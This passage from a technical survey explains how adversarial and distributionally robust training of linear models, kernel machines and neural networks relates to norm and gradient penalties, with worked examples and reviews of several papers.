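The weights can also form a matrix W, in which case w·δ becomes the sum of the products of matching entries of W and the disturbance. If the opponent's matrix has spectral norm at most ε, the largest change in the score is ε times the *nuclear norm* of W. This is the sum of W's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. If W has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its nuclear norm is 4, and the opponent achieves a change of 4ε by adding ε to both diagonal entries. With a Frobenius limit of ε instead, the largest change would be √10·ε, or about 3.16ε.

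A nuclear norm penalty sets singular values to zero, as the Lasso does with weights, and so favours matrices built from a few simple patterns. Statisticians use it to fill in incomplete tables, such as viewers' ratings of films. Bertsimas and Copenhaver's general theorem covers this penalty too, provided the loss is an unsquared norm. But the robust interpretation seems strained for film ratings, because the inputs record only which viewer rated which film, and there is little reason to doubt them. The usual justification, that a few shared tastes explain most ratings, seems stronger.

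### The cost of solving these problems

General-purpose solvers can handle any of these programs but become slow on large datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues solved the wheat problem in work that also covers logistic regression. There, gradient descent slows down because the norm has a kink, either where all the weights are zero or wherever any single weight is zero, depending on the norm.

Ribeiro and colleagues make the loss smooth by replacing ε‖w‖_* with a new variable t and requiring that t ≥ ε‖w‖_*. After each gradient step, the solver moves w and t to the nearest values that satisfy this constraint. For maximum-norm attacks, this mainly involves sorting the weights by size. After k steps, the guaranteed gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for the direct method. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with the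 direct method, 100 with the smooth loss and 10 with momentum. The multi-step attacks used to train deep networks offer no advantage here, because a formula gives the worst perturbation of a linear model in one step.

*Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026) saves time by identifying data points that cannot affect the solution. Its SVM lets each point move by up to ρ in Euclidean distance and keeps the penalty ½‖w‖². This penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a known minimum rate, so if the objective at the current weights is within G of its minimum, the optimal weights lie within √(2G) of the current ones. The solver can compute an upper bound on G from the dual problem without knowing the optimum.

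For example, suppose G = 0.02, so the optimal weights are at most 0.2 away from the current weights, which have length 2. A point has length 1, a budget of 0.05 and a current margin of 1.5. At the optimum, its margin under attack is at least 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.05 × 2.2 = 1.19. This exceeds 1, so the point's loss is zero and the solver can drop it. Similarly, if a point's margin under attack is certain to be below 1 at the optimum, the solver can fix its dual variable in advance.

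The dual problem also shows when the budget ρ is so large that all-zero weights are optimal. If the two classes have the same number of points, this happens exactly when ρ is at least half the distance between the class averages, however weak the penalty. At that budget, the opponent can move both averages to the same place.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of penalty strength and budget on each of two datasets. Screening settled the status of 96.5% to 98.9% of the points in a 569-sample breast cancer dataset, and of 89.3% to 99.8% in Spambase. Training was 1.07 to 18.96 times faster on the cancer data and 1.54 to 9.85 times faster on Spambase. The baseline was a general-purpose solver, so the gain over a specialised one would probably be smaller.

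## What changes when the uncertainty is about the distribution and not the data points?

In the problems so far, the opponent moves data points, but in *distributionally robust optimisation* it replaces the whole distribution of the data with a nearby one. The model then minimises its worst expected loss over all such distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Under one common measure of nearness, the problem again gives a norm penalty, and this time the result also covers separable data.

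### Moving probability at a cost

The training data define a distribution that gives each of the m data points a probability of 1/m. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose one distribution has half its probability at 1 and half at 3, and another has half at 2 and half at 4. Moving the probability at 1 to 2 and the probability at 3 to 4 gives a total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, while moving 1 to 4 and 3 to 2 gives ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, so the distance is 1.

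A *Wasserstein ball* of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the training data. With data points at 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.2, the opponent could do any of the following:

- move both points by 0.2
- move one point by 0.4
- move a tenth of all the probability by 2
- move a thousandth of it by 200

The first two moves were already possible with a total budget of 0.4. The other two split a data point, which no opponent in the earlier problems could do.

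### The worst expected loss of a linear model

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that for a linear model with a convex loss

worst expected loss over the ball = average training loss + ε·L·‖w‖_*

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, meaning its steepest slope. It is 1 for the hinge loss, the logistic loss and the absolute error. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, L equals the threshold.

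The upper bound follows as before. Moving an input by δ changes the score by at most ‖w‖_*‖δ‖, and so changes the loss by at most L‖w‖_*‖δ‖. Summing over all the probability moved bounds the change in expected loss by ε·L·‖w‖_*.

The opponent approaches the bound by moving a tiny share of one data point's probability mass very far in the worst direction. Even if the loss is flat at the starting point, its average slope over a long enough distance comes close to L.

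This also removes the non-separability condition. In the earlier example with three points, the margins were 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, the dual norm of the weights was 3, and the total budget was 0.1, an average of 0.1/3 per point. Moving the whole third point by 0.1 lowers its margin only to 1.1, so the hinge loss stays at zero. If the opponent instead moves 1% of that point by 10, the margin of this part falls by 30 to −28.6 and its loss becomes 29.6, which raises the total loss by 0.296. Moving 0.1% of the point by 100 raises the total by 0.2996. As the fraction shrinks and the distance grows to use the same budget, the increase approaches 0.3, which is exactly the SVM penalty.

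Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that if the data are not separable, the opponent gains nothing by splitting points, and the worst case is the same as with a total budget. The logistic loss never meets their condition for this, because its slope reaches 1 only at infinitely negative margins. The Wasserstein result still applies, so logistic regression with a norm penalty is exactly a robust optimisation problem.

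However, the worst case this protects against is quite different from an attack that changes every image slightly. In the example, no distribution in the ball attains the worst case, and those that come close place a tiny amount of probability extremely far from the data.

### Conditions for the equality

For the penalty to be exact, the inputs must be unbounded, because otherwise the opponent cannot move probability far enough. If no point in the example can move by more than 1, the opponent does best to move a tenth of the third point's weight by 1, which raises the total loss by 0.26 instead of 0.3. For bounded inputs such as pixels, the penalty is only an upper bound on the increase. For the hinge loss and other piecewise linear losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues can still solve the bounded problem exactly, as a larger convex program.

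The labels must also be fixed, so moving probability from one label to another has infinite transport cost. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this assumption counterintuitive because it treats every recorded output as exact. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, analyse regression when changing a target has the same transport cost per unit as changing an input. The penalty becomes ε·L·max(‖β‖_*, 1), because the opponent makes whichever change raises the loss more. Once the dual norm of β is below 1, the penalty is constant and no longer shrinks the weights. In classification, a finite transport cost for changing labels leads to a convex program that is not a simple penalty.

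Finally, the slope of the loss must be bounded. Squared error fails this condition because, if the opponent moves a share s of the probability by ε/s, the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to ε²/s, which has no limit as s shrinks. The loss must also stay steep far from the data, so a loss that levels off for badly misclassified points would not qualify. Gao and colleagues extend the result to non-convex losses but keep this requirement.

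### The square-root Lasso again

Squared error needs a cost that rises faster with distance. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, charge the squared distance for each move. If the average cost may be at most ε² and the targets are fixed, then

worst mean squared error = (root-mean-square error + ε‖β‖_*)²

If the maximum norm measures the moves, the expression in brackets is the objective of the square-root Lasso.

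As in the proof for least squares, the best attack moves each point in proportion to its residual. With residuals of 3 and 4, ‖β‖₁ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the points move by 0.085 and 0.113. The root-mean-square error rises from 3.536 to 3.836, an increase of exactly 0.3. With a per-sample budget of 0.1, both points move by 0.1 and the error reaches only 3.833. No point moves an extreme distance, because distances are squared and a long move would use too much of the budget.

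The square-root Lasso thus has a second uncertainty set, besides the separate limits on columns that Xu and colleagues used. Blanchet and colleagues argue that their version has a practical advantage because statistical theory describes how far a sample typically lies from the distribution that produced it, which gives a way to choose the radius.

### Choosing the radius

One way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. The worst expected loss over the ball would then be an upper bound, at that confidence, on the expected loss on new data. But samples approach the true distribution slowly in Wasserstein distance. With m samples and d inputs, the required radius shrinks roughly as m^(−1/d), so with ten inputs, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

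Blanchet and colleagues require only that the ball contain at least one distribution under which the true coefficients are the best fit. In the training data, the noise is slightly correlated with the inputs by chance, so some other coefficients fit better than the true ones. The radius only has to be large enough for the ball to include a distribution without these correlations. They choose the smallest radius that achieves this with the desired confidence, and it shrinks as 1/√m.

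For linear regression with normal noise, the calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate Σ, the matrix of average products of the inputs.
2. Draw many normal vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, measure each in the norm that limits the opponent's moves, and find the 95th percentile of the results.
3. Multiply this percentile by √(π/(π − 2)), about 1.66, and divide by √m.

The result is the penalty strength. For the square-root Lasso with 1,000 data points and 100 independent inputs of variance 1, the percentile is about 3.47 and the penalty strength is about 0.18. With 10,000 inputs, the penalty strength rises only to about 0.24. The calculation does not depend on the size of the noise, although the shape of its distribution affects the constant 1.66.

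In experiments on simulated and real data, Blanchet and colleagues found that this choice performed about as well as cross-validation, without requiring repeated fitting. They also prove that, in large samples, the minimum of the worst-case loss is, with high probability, within a constant times 1/√m of the lowest achievable expected loss.

The rule assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise is independent of the inputs. A ball this small usually doesn't contain the true distribution, so the simple justification for the ball no longer applies. Like the radius that Ribeiro and colleagues derived for adversarial training, this radius reflects sampling error, not how far an attacker can perturb the inputs.

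### Other losses and small radii

The Wasserstein distance comes in different orders. Order 1 limits the average distance moved, and order 2 limits the root-mean-square distance, as in the result for the square-root Lasso. Order ∞ limits the largest distance, so each point can move by up to ε. Gao and colleagues show that the order ∞ problem needs no splitting of points, which makes it the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve.

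For a general smooth loss, Gao and colleagues show that a small radius adds a penalty on the *input gradient*, the derivative of the loss with respect to the data. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of this gradient at data point i. Moving the point a small distance t in the worst direction raises its loss by about t·gᵢ. The best use of the budget depends on the order:

- Under order ∞, the opponent moves every point by ε, and the average loss rises by about ε times the mean of the gᵢ.
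- Under order 2, the opponent moves each point in proportion to gᵢ, and the rise is about ε times their root mean square.
- Under order 1, the opponent spends everything on the steepest point, and the rise is about ε times the largest gᵢ.

In logistic regression, gᵢ is ‖w‖_* times the probability the model gives to the wrong label, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula at small radii. For two points with the earlier margins of 3 and −3, these probabilities are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the penalty is 0.50·ε‖w‖_* for order ∞, 0.67·ε‖w‖_* for order 2 and 0.95·ε‖w‖_* for order 1.

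The exact penalty for order 1 is ε‖w‖_*, not 0.95 times that. This gap remains however small the radius, because the opponent can still move a little probability to a distant, steeper part of the loss. Gao and colleagues therefore require the sample to grow as the radius shrinks. They also assume the data come from a continuous density, so that some training point eventually lands where the loss is almost as steep as possible. For orders of 2 and above, the approximation also works for a fixed dataset, with an error at most proportional to ε² if the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

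| Model and loss | Limit of ε on | Effect of the worst case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, convex loss with bounded slope | average distance | adds ε·L·‖w‖_* to the average loss | exact at every radius |
| Linear model, squared error | root-mean-square distance | adds ε‖β‖_* to the root-mean-square error | exact at every radius |
| Any model whose loss has a bounded slope in the input | average distance | adds at most ε times the steepest slope | upper bound at every radius |
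| Any model with a smooth loss | distance of any order | adds about ε times the mean, root mean square or largest gᵢ, or a similar average | approximate at small radii |

The exact results assume unbounded inputs and fixed labels. In a nonlinear model, the input gradient varies from point to point, so the penalty in the last row is on sensitivity to the inputs and depends on the weights only indirectly.

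Other measures of nearness do not lead to a norm penalty. A *φ-divergence*, for example, measures how much the probabilities of the existing data points have changed. Suppose two points have losses of 1 and 3. If the opponent changes their probabilities from 50% each to 40% and 60%, the expected loss rises from 2 to 2.2. This increase of 0.2 is the relative change in each probability (20%) times the standard deviation of the losses (1). Kuhn and colleagues prove that for small radii the penalty is generally proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. Because this opponent can only reweight the data points and can't alter any input, the penalty is zero if a model has zero loss on every training point.

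### Discrete inputs

Many datasets mix continuous inputs with discrete ones, such as a patient's marital status. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, find discrete inputs in 240 of the 496 classification datasets in the UCI repository, a widely used public collection. For linear models with both kinds of input, they prove that no penalty on the weights reproduces the Wasserstein problem once the radius is large enough, even if the labels are fixed. The penalty here has to be the same function of the weights for every dataset, since otherwise one could always define it as the worst-case loss minus the average loss.

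This is because, much as with the deleted words in Globerson and Roweis's emails, the damage an opponent can do depends on the input's current value, while a norm of the weights doesn't depend on that value.

Belbasi and colleagues illustrate this with one input that is either −1 or 1 and agrees with the label 80% of the time. With a weight of 1 and ten random samples, the average hinge loss was 0.41. An opponent limited to the two possible values cannot raise it above 2. If the opponent can use any value, the worst-case loss grows without limit as the radius increases. At a radius of 0.85, this unrestricted opponent placed about 6% of the probability on impossible values, whose average size was 2.29.

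As with pixels, the bounds on the input, not the gaps between its values, rule out the penalty. Belbasi and colleagues show that, with a suitable measure of distance, treating an input as discrete is equivalent to letting it vary continuously between its extreme values.

Belbasi and colleagues also found that the loss on new data tended to fall as they treated more of the binary inputs as binary. They generated 100 datasets for each of six losses, each with 20 data points and 20 binary inputs, and chose the radius by cross-validation. The choice of robust problem matters more with so few data points than it would in a large dataset. For the hinge loss with 2,500 points and 30 inputs, three quarters of them discrete, their algorithm took a median of 1.2 seconds, while a general solver took 147 seconds on the equivalent bounded problem.

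### Is the robust form better than an explicit penalty?

When the equality is exact, the robust problem and the penalty give the same weights, so the robust form can only help with choosing the norm and the radius. Otherwise, either can be the better choice. Kuhn and colleagues point out that adding an explicit variance penalty can make even simple convex problems NP-hard. Minimising the worst case over a φ-divergence ball has nearly the same effect at small radii and keeps the problem convex.

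Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, make the opposite case for Wasserstein problems, which can themselves be NP-hard. They penalise the input gradient directly at scenarios the user selects, such as a representative part of the data or past crises. In a stock-ordering problem with several products, this gave a tractable substitute for an NP-hard robust problem. In a portfolio problem, including data from past crises improved results on new data.

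Fonseca and Junca also built an example in which orders 1 and 2 gave similar average losses, but order 2 led to larger extreme losses. A user who picks an order for mathematical convenience may therefore be choosing a level of risk without knowing it. But they prove that their penalty is equivalent to a modified Wasserstein problem whose ball depends on the decision. Their penalty's advantage is therefore mainly in computation and in the freedom to choose the scenarios.

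*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies the same penalty to training language models on human preferences. The aim is for models to cope with users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. The paper builds on REBEL, a method in which the model generates two responses to a prompt. Training then fits the change in the responses' relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards, using squared error. In the Wasserstein version, the worst case over distributions becomes a gradient penalty on this regression.

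Sahu and Wells report that their family of methods, which also includes versions based on φ-divergences, outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods on three preference benchmarks. Their theoretical guarantees assume linear rewards and a simplified, log-linear language model. The practical Wasserstein algorithm is an explicit penalty, so its results are evidence for penalising gradients but can't show that solving the full min-max problem would do better.

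## Does the equivalence hold when inputs pass through a fixed nonlinear map?

A linear model can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary. To get a curved boundary, we can send each input x through a fixed nonlinear map Φ and fit a linear model to the results, called *features*. The score is then w·Φ(x). For example, if x is a single number and Φ(x) = (x, x²), the score is a quadratic in x. The model is still linear in w, so a norm penalty still matches a robust problem, but the opponent in that problem changes the features, while a real attacker can only change x.

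### Disturbed features that no input produces

A *kernel machine* is a linear model whose feature space may have infinitely many dimensions. It never computes Φ, only the inner products k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which are called the *kernel*. The kernel is enough because the norm penalty removes any part of w at right angles to all the training features, which would add to the norm without changing the training scores. The best w is therefore a weighted sum of training features, and the score of a new input is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training inputs. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), is close to 1 for similar inputs and fades to zero over a distance set by the width σ. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), has a sharp peak instead of a rounded one.

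Xu and colleagues extend their SVM theorem to inputs that pass through a fixed nonlinear map Φ. If the features of the two classes are not separable, the hinge loss plus ε‖w‖ equals the worst-case hinge loss when the opponent may move the training features by a total length of at most ε. The proof is the same as in the linear case, with Φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ.

Most of these moves produce features that no input has. In the quadratic example, take x = 1 and w = (2, −1), which gives a score of 2x − x² = 1. An opponent who can move the features (1, 1) a distance of 0.1 lowers the score most by moving them to about (0.911, 1.045), a drop of 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.224. No x has these features, because 0.911² is about 0.83, not 1.045. If the opponent has to use a real input whose features lie within 0.1 of the original ones, x can only range from about 0.954 to 1.044. The score peaks at x = 1 and falls by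 at most about 0.002 in this range, so the penalty overstates the damage at this point about a hundredfold.

The Gaussian kernel has the same problem. Since k(x, x) = 1, every feature vector has length 1, so any disturbance that changes its length produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any input.

### Carrying the protection back to the inputs

The feature-space guarantee still implies a guarantee for inputs, because a small change to x moves Φ(x) only a little. Xu and colleagues get the distance by expanding the square:

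‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x + δ, x)

Their lemma states that if a function of ‖δ‖ bounds the right-hand side and shrinks to zero with δ, its square root bounds how far the features move. Such a function exists for any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs. A classifier that withstands all feature disturbances up to this bound therefore also withstands the input change.

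For the Gaussian kernel, the right-hand side is 2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖²/(2σ²)), which is at most ‖δ‖²/σ². The score therefore changes by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/σ at every input, including unseen ones. The penalty on ‖w‖ limits sensitivity here, but the kernel's width σ matters just as much. The type of kernel also matters. With σ = 1, an input change of length 0.1 moves the features by 0.10 under the Gaussian kernel and by 0.44 under the Laplacian kernel.

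The guarantee fails for large attacks. Under a Gaussian kernel, the features of any two inputs are less than √2 apart, so a flat boundary cannot be more than about 0.71 from points on both sides. For images of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a kernel of width 4, changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the features by 0.22, which a boundary might withstand. A change of 40/255 moves them by 0.95, and no flat boundary can protect both classes against every feature disturbance of that size.

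The features of distinct inputs under a Gaussian kernel are also always separable, so the theorem's non-separability condition never holds. The penalised objective is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as it is for a linear classifier on separable data. The distributional version doesn't need this condition, but its worst case moves a small amount of probability extremely far, and no input maps to a point that far away in this feature space.

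### What the 2013 comment refutes

In Theorem 14, in an appendix to their paper, Xu and colleagues made a stronger claim about kernels that decrease with the distance between inputs. They claimed that the highest score an opponent can reach by changing the input by up to c *equals* the highest score reachable by moving the features by up to √(2k(0) − 2k(c)), where k(c) is the kernel's value at distance c. If this were true, a feature-space penalty would correspond exactly to attacks on inputs.

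Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, refute the claimed equality with a Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x). The score of any input x′ is then k(x, x′), which is at most 1. Since x already scores 1, changing the input cannot raise the score, but moving the features directly can, by making Φ(x) longer. With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, the two sides are 1 and about 1.10. The proof fails because it requires the features of real inputs to come arbitrarily close to every point in the feature space, but they all have length 1.

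Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out that the rest of the paper is unaffected, because no other result used Theorem 14. The equivalence for disturbed features, the lemma and the consistency proof are still correct. The lemma also proves half of Theorem 14, namely that the worst input change is never worse than the worst feature disturbance of the corresponding length.

### Training against disturbed features

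Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use this one-sided bound as a training method. They give each data point its own feature budget of ε and minimise the worst squared error. As in their earlier work on linear regression, the inner maximum has a formula, and the objective becomes

mean of (|yᵢ − w·Φ(xᵢ)| + ε‖w‖)²

Training directly against changes to the inputs is also a convex problem in w, but finding the worst input is generally intractable because the score can rise and fall many times within the allowed range of changes.

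The algorithm relies on an identity. For positive a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1, and the best η is a/(a + b). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) If a is the absolute residual |rᵢ| and b is ε‖w‖, each step of the algorithm is an ordinary kernel ridge regression in which data point i has the weight 1 + ε‖w‖/|rᵢ| and the penalty strength is

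λ = ε² + ε × (mean of |rᵢ|)/‖w‖

The algorithm solves this regression, updates the weights and λ from the new residuals, and repeats, usually a few times. A small constant keeps the weights finite when a residual is close to zero.

With ε and ‖w‖ fixed, λ increases with the residuals. If ε = 0.1, ‖w‖ = 2 and the mean absolute residual is 0.5, λ is 0.035. Doubling the residuals raises it to 0.06. Ribeiro and colleagues consider a true function that belongs to the feature space, has norm R and is observed with noise of size s. They prove that a radius proportional to 1/√n then gives an average squared error of order sR/√n on the n training inputs. Their bound for kernel ridge regression matches this only if λ is proportional to s/R, which the analyst rarely knows. If λ is chosen proportional to 1/√n without using s/R, the bound is of order (s² + R²)/√n.

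In simulations, the adaptation was only partial. On a smooth target function, test error fell about as fast with the default radius as with cross-validated ridge regression as the data grew. On a non-smooth target with one of the smoother kernels, ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of about 2.3 with the default radius, compared with about 4.3 with cross-validated ridge regression.

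Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked the inputs of the trained models. The table gives the share of variance each model explains on the abalone dataset, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from physical measurements. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack of 0.1 | Maximum-norm attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
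| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Disturbed features, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Disturbed features, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Disturbed features, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Disturbed inputs, maximum norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on disturbed features clearly helped against attacks on inputs, and at the default radius it did not worsen results on clean data. More surprisingly, it beat training on disturbed inputs, which targets the attack itself. The input-trained models performed almost exactly like ridge regression on all five datasets, which suggests that their training never produced strong attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise. They give the training radius of these models as 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table.

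The comparison with ridge regression is also incomplete, because it used a λ chosen by cross-validation for clean accuracy, and nobody tested a stronger penalty under attack. In linear regression the adversarial and penalised solutions are usually close, so a larger λ might well give most of the same protection.

The protected input radius is also smaller than the paper's formulas give, because they contain ε where the kernel distance requires ε². For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of length up to 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.32.

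### Kernel classifiers under attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of experiments. They trained Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines with squared, hinge and logistic losses, and compared them with fully connected and convolutional networks. Most of the tests used three ten-class sets of small greyscale images: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten digits (QMNIST). For each type of model, they picked the version with the best clean accuracy on validation data, attacked it with two gradient-based methods and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

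The most striking result is on KMNIST, with an attacker who can change every pixel by 40/255. Kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel, trained without attacks, kept 73.4% accuracy. An adversarially trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, kept 28.0%, and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1%.

However, Yadav and colleagues had trained both networks against perturbations of only 16/255, and the test used 2.5 times that radius. Adversarial training does not aim to protect a model against perturbations so much larger than those used in training. Another measurement suggests that the kernel model's advantage is still real. The researchers estimated the smallest perturbation that fools each model on 423 random test images. The median was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for either adversarially trained network.

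Among models trained without attacks, the ranking depends on the radius. These are the accuracies on KMNIST, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| LeNet | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
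| WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |

At 8/255 the large network is the most robust of the five, and the kernel machines take the lead only at larger radii. On Fashion-MNIST they lead much earlier. At 8/255, Laplacian kernel ridge regression kept 66.3% there, LeNet 26.9% and the large network 0.02%. (For the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, the paper's text gives 16.2% instead of the 3.9% in its table.)

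### Is the penalty responsible?

If the norm penalty caused this robustness, changing the penalty's strength should change the robustness. Yadav and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty strength λ in Laplacian kernel ridge regression while keeping the kernel width fixed. Small and moderate values of λ made little difference. Much larger values improved accuracy under strong attacks on the three greyscale datasets but lowered clean accuracy. They gave no consistent benefit on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

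The choice of kernel mattered more. Narrower Laplacian kernels were generally more robust under strong attacks, though again often less accurate on clean data, while the effect of width was less regular for Gaussian kernels. Smoother kernels were less robust on three of four datasets. The feature-space bound does not predict this pattern, because for a given ‖w‖ it allows a larger change in the score when the kernel is narrower or has a sharper peak. The bound still holds, since ‖w‖ also changes with the kernel, but it is evidently too loose to rank these models.

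The choice of loss made the largest difference. At 40/255 on KMNIST, the Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% with the logistic loss and 12.5% with the squared loss. For the logistic models, the researchers tuned the width and the learning rate but reported no search over penalty strengths, so it's hard to attribute the study's best result to an explicit penalty.

An implicit penalty is still possible. When λ is very large, kernel ridge regression reduces to comparing an input's total similarity to the training examples of each class. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero, produces the same rule after its first step. A logistic model whose training stops early may therefore behave like a heavily penalised one. This would fit its lower clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (87.0%, against 90.3% for Laplacian kernel ridge regression). Testing the idea would require measuring the norms of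 the trained models and comparing kernels and losses at equal clean accuracy.

If the kernel acts on pixel values between 0 and 1, the feature-space argument also cannot guarantee robustness to an attack of radius 40/255, even at a width of 4, the largest that Yadav and colleagues tried for the logistic models. The model would then be accurate at that radius because real images can produce only a few of the feature disturbances that the penalty covers.

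They also trained kernel logistic regression against attacks, replacing the worst case with a penalty on the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This model was even more robust than the ordinary one, so the ordinary one had not reached the limit of robustness that its kernel allows. Training on Fashion-MNIST took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary version.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee and that attacks designed for networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are. As a check, they ran an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. It was weaker than the gradient attacks on every exact kernel machine, which is reassuring, though not conclusive. But it was far stronger on a random-feature approximation of the Laplacian kernel. At 8/255 on KMNIST, it cut accuracy to 30.1%, compared with 84.6%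 under the gradient attack.

The datasets are another limitation, since the researchers deliberately chose simple tasks on which kernel machines are competitive. On CIFAR-10 they tested only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under Euclidean attacks and better under maximum-norm attacks, which contradicts the paper's statement that kernel machines were consistently more robust on CIFAR-10.

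On SVHN, a Gaussian kernel machine with a fixed map reached a clean accuracy of only 62.6% and an accuracy of 34.4% at 8/255. A variant that adjusts the kernel to the data during training raised clean accuracy to 82.5% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 21.3%.

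## What remains of the equivalence in a network with several layers?

A kernel machine applies a fixed map to its inputs and learns only the weights that follow. A neural network learns the map as well. Most networks build it from *ReLU units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer network adds up the outputs of many such units:

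f(x) = Σ vⱼ · relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where relu(z) = max(z, 0)

The network's output is linear in x only as long as no unit switches on or off. The proofs for linear models establish an upper bound on the damage and then construct a perturbation that reaches it. In a network, a weaker upper bound still holds, but in general no perturbation reaches it.

### Why the worst perturbation has no formula

As a perturbation grows, it can switch units on and off, so the best direction for a small first step may be a poor one for the largest perturbation allowed. A small construction shows that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two layers. Each input represents a node of a graph. Each link between nodes i and j adds two units to the network, relu(xᵢ − xⱼ) and relu(xⱼ − xᵢ), which together contribute |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the output. An opponent starts at x = 0 and tries to maximise the output by changing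 each input by up to ε.

The output is convex in the inputs, so some worst perturbation sets every input to either ε or −ε. The signs split the nodes into two groups, and each link between the groups adds 2ε to the output. Finding the worst perturbation therefore means finding the split with the most links between the groups, which is the NP-hard problem called maximum cut.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, brought robust optimisation to networks in spite of this. They took the equivalences for ridge regression, the Lasso and the SVM as their motivation and wrote adversarial training as a robust problem. Since they considered the exact inner maximum intractable, they replaced the loss around each example with its first-order approximation:

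max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖_*

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The right-hand side is the input-gradient penalty that Gao and colleagues derived for small radii. The matching perturbation is the worst one for a linear model whose weights equal the gradient. Under the maximum norm, it moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is the attack Goodfellow and colleagues had used.

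The algorithm of Shaham and colleagues takes one such step up for each example, then one step down for the weights. It needs two passes through the network instead of one, so they expected training to take twice as long. They reported better resistance to attacks and higher accuracy on unaltered test data, but Bunzel later measured losses in accuracy on unaltered data across many adversarially trained models.

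In a linear model the gradient of the score is w at every input, so the first-order penalty is a penalty on the weights. For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_M, the gradient of the output is the product

W_M D_{M−1}(x) W_{M−1} … D₁(x) W₁

Each D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. The weights are fixed, but these masks change with the input, so the gradient can change too. In the network relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂), for example, both units are on at (2, 1), and the gradient is (0, 2), with length 2. At (1, 2) only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41. At (−2, 1) both units are off and the gradient is zero. A norm of the weights has the same value at every input, so it cannot equal all three lengths.

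The first-order approximation can also fail. The network 1 − 10·relu(x − 0.05) outputs 1 and has zero gradient at x = 0, so the first-order penalty there is zero for every ε. But moving x to 0.2 activates the unit and lowers the output to −0.5.

### The upper bound that survives

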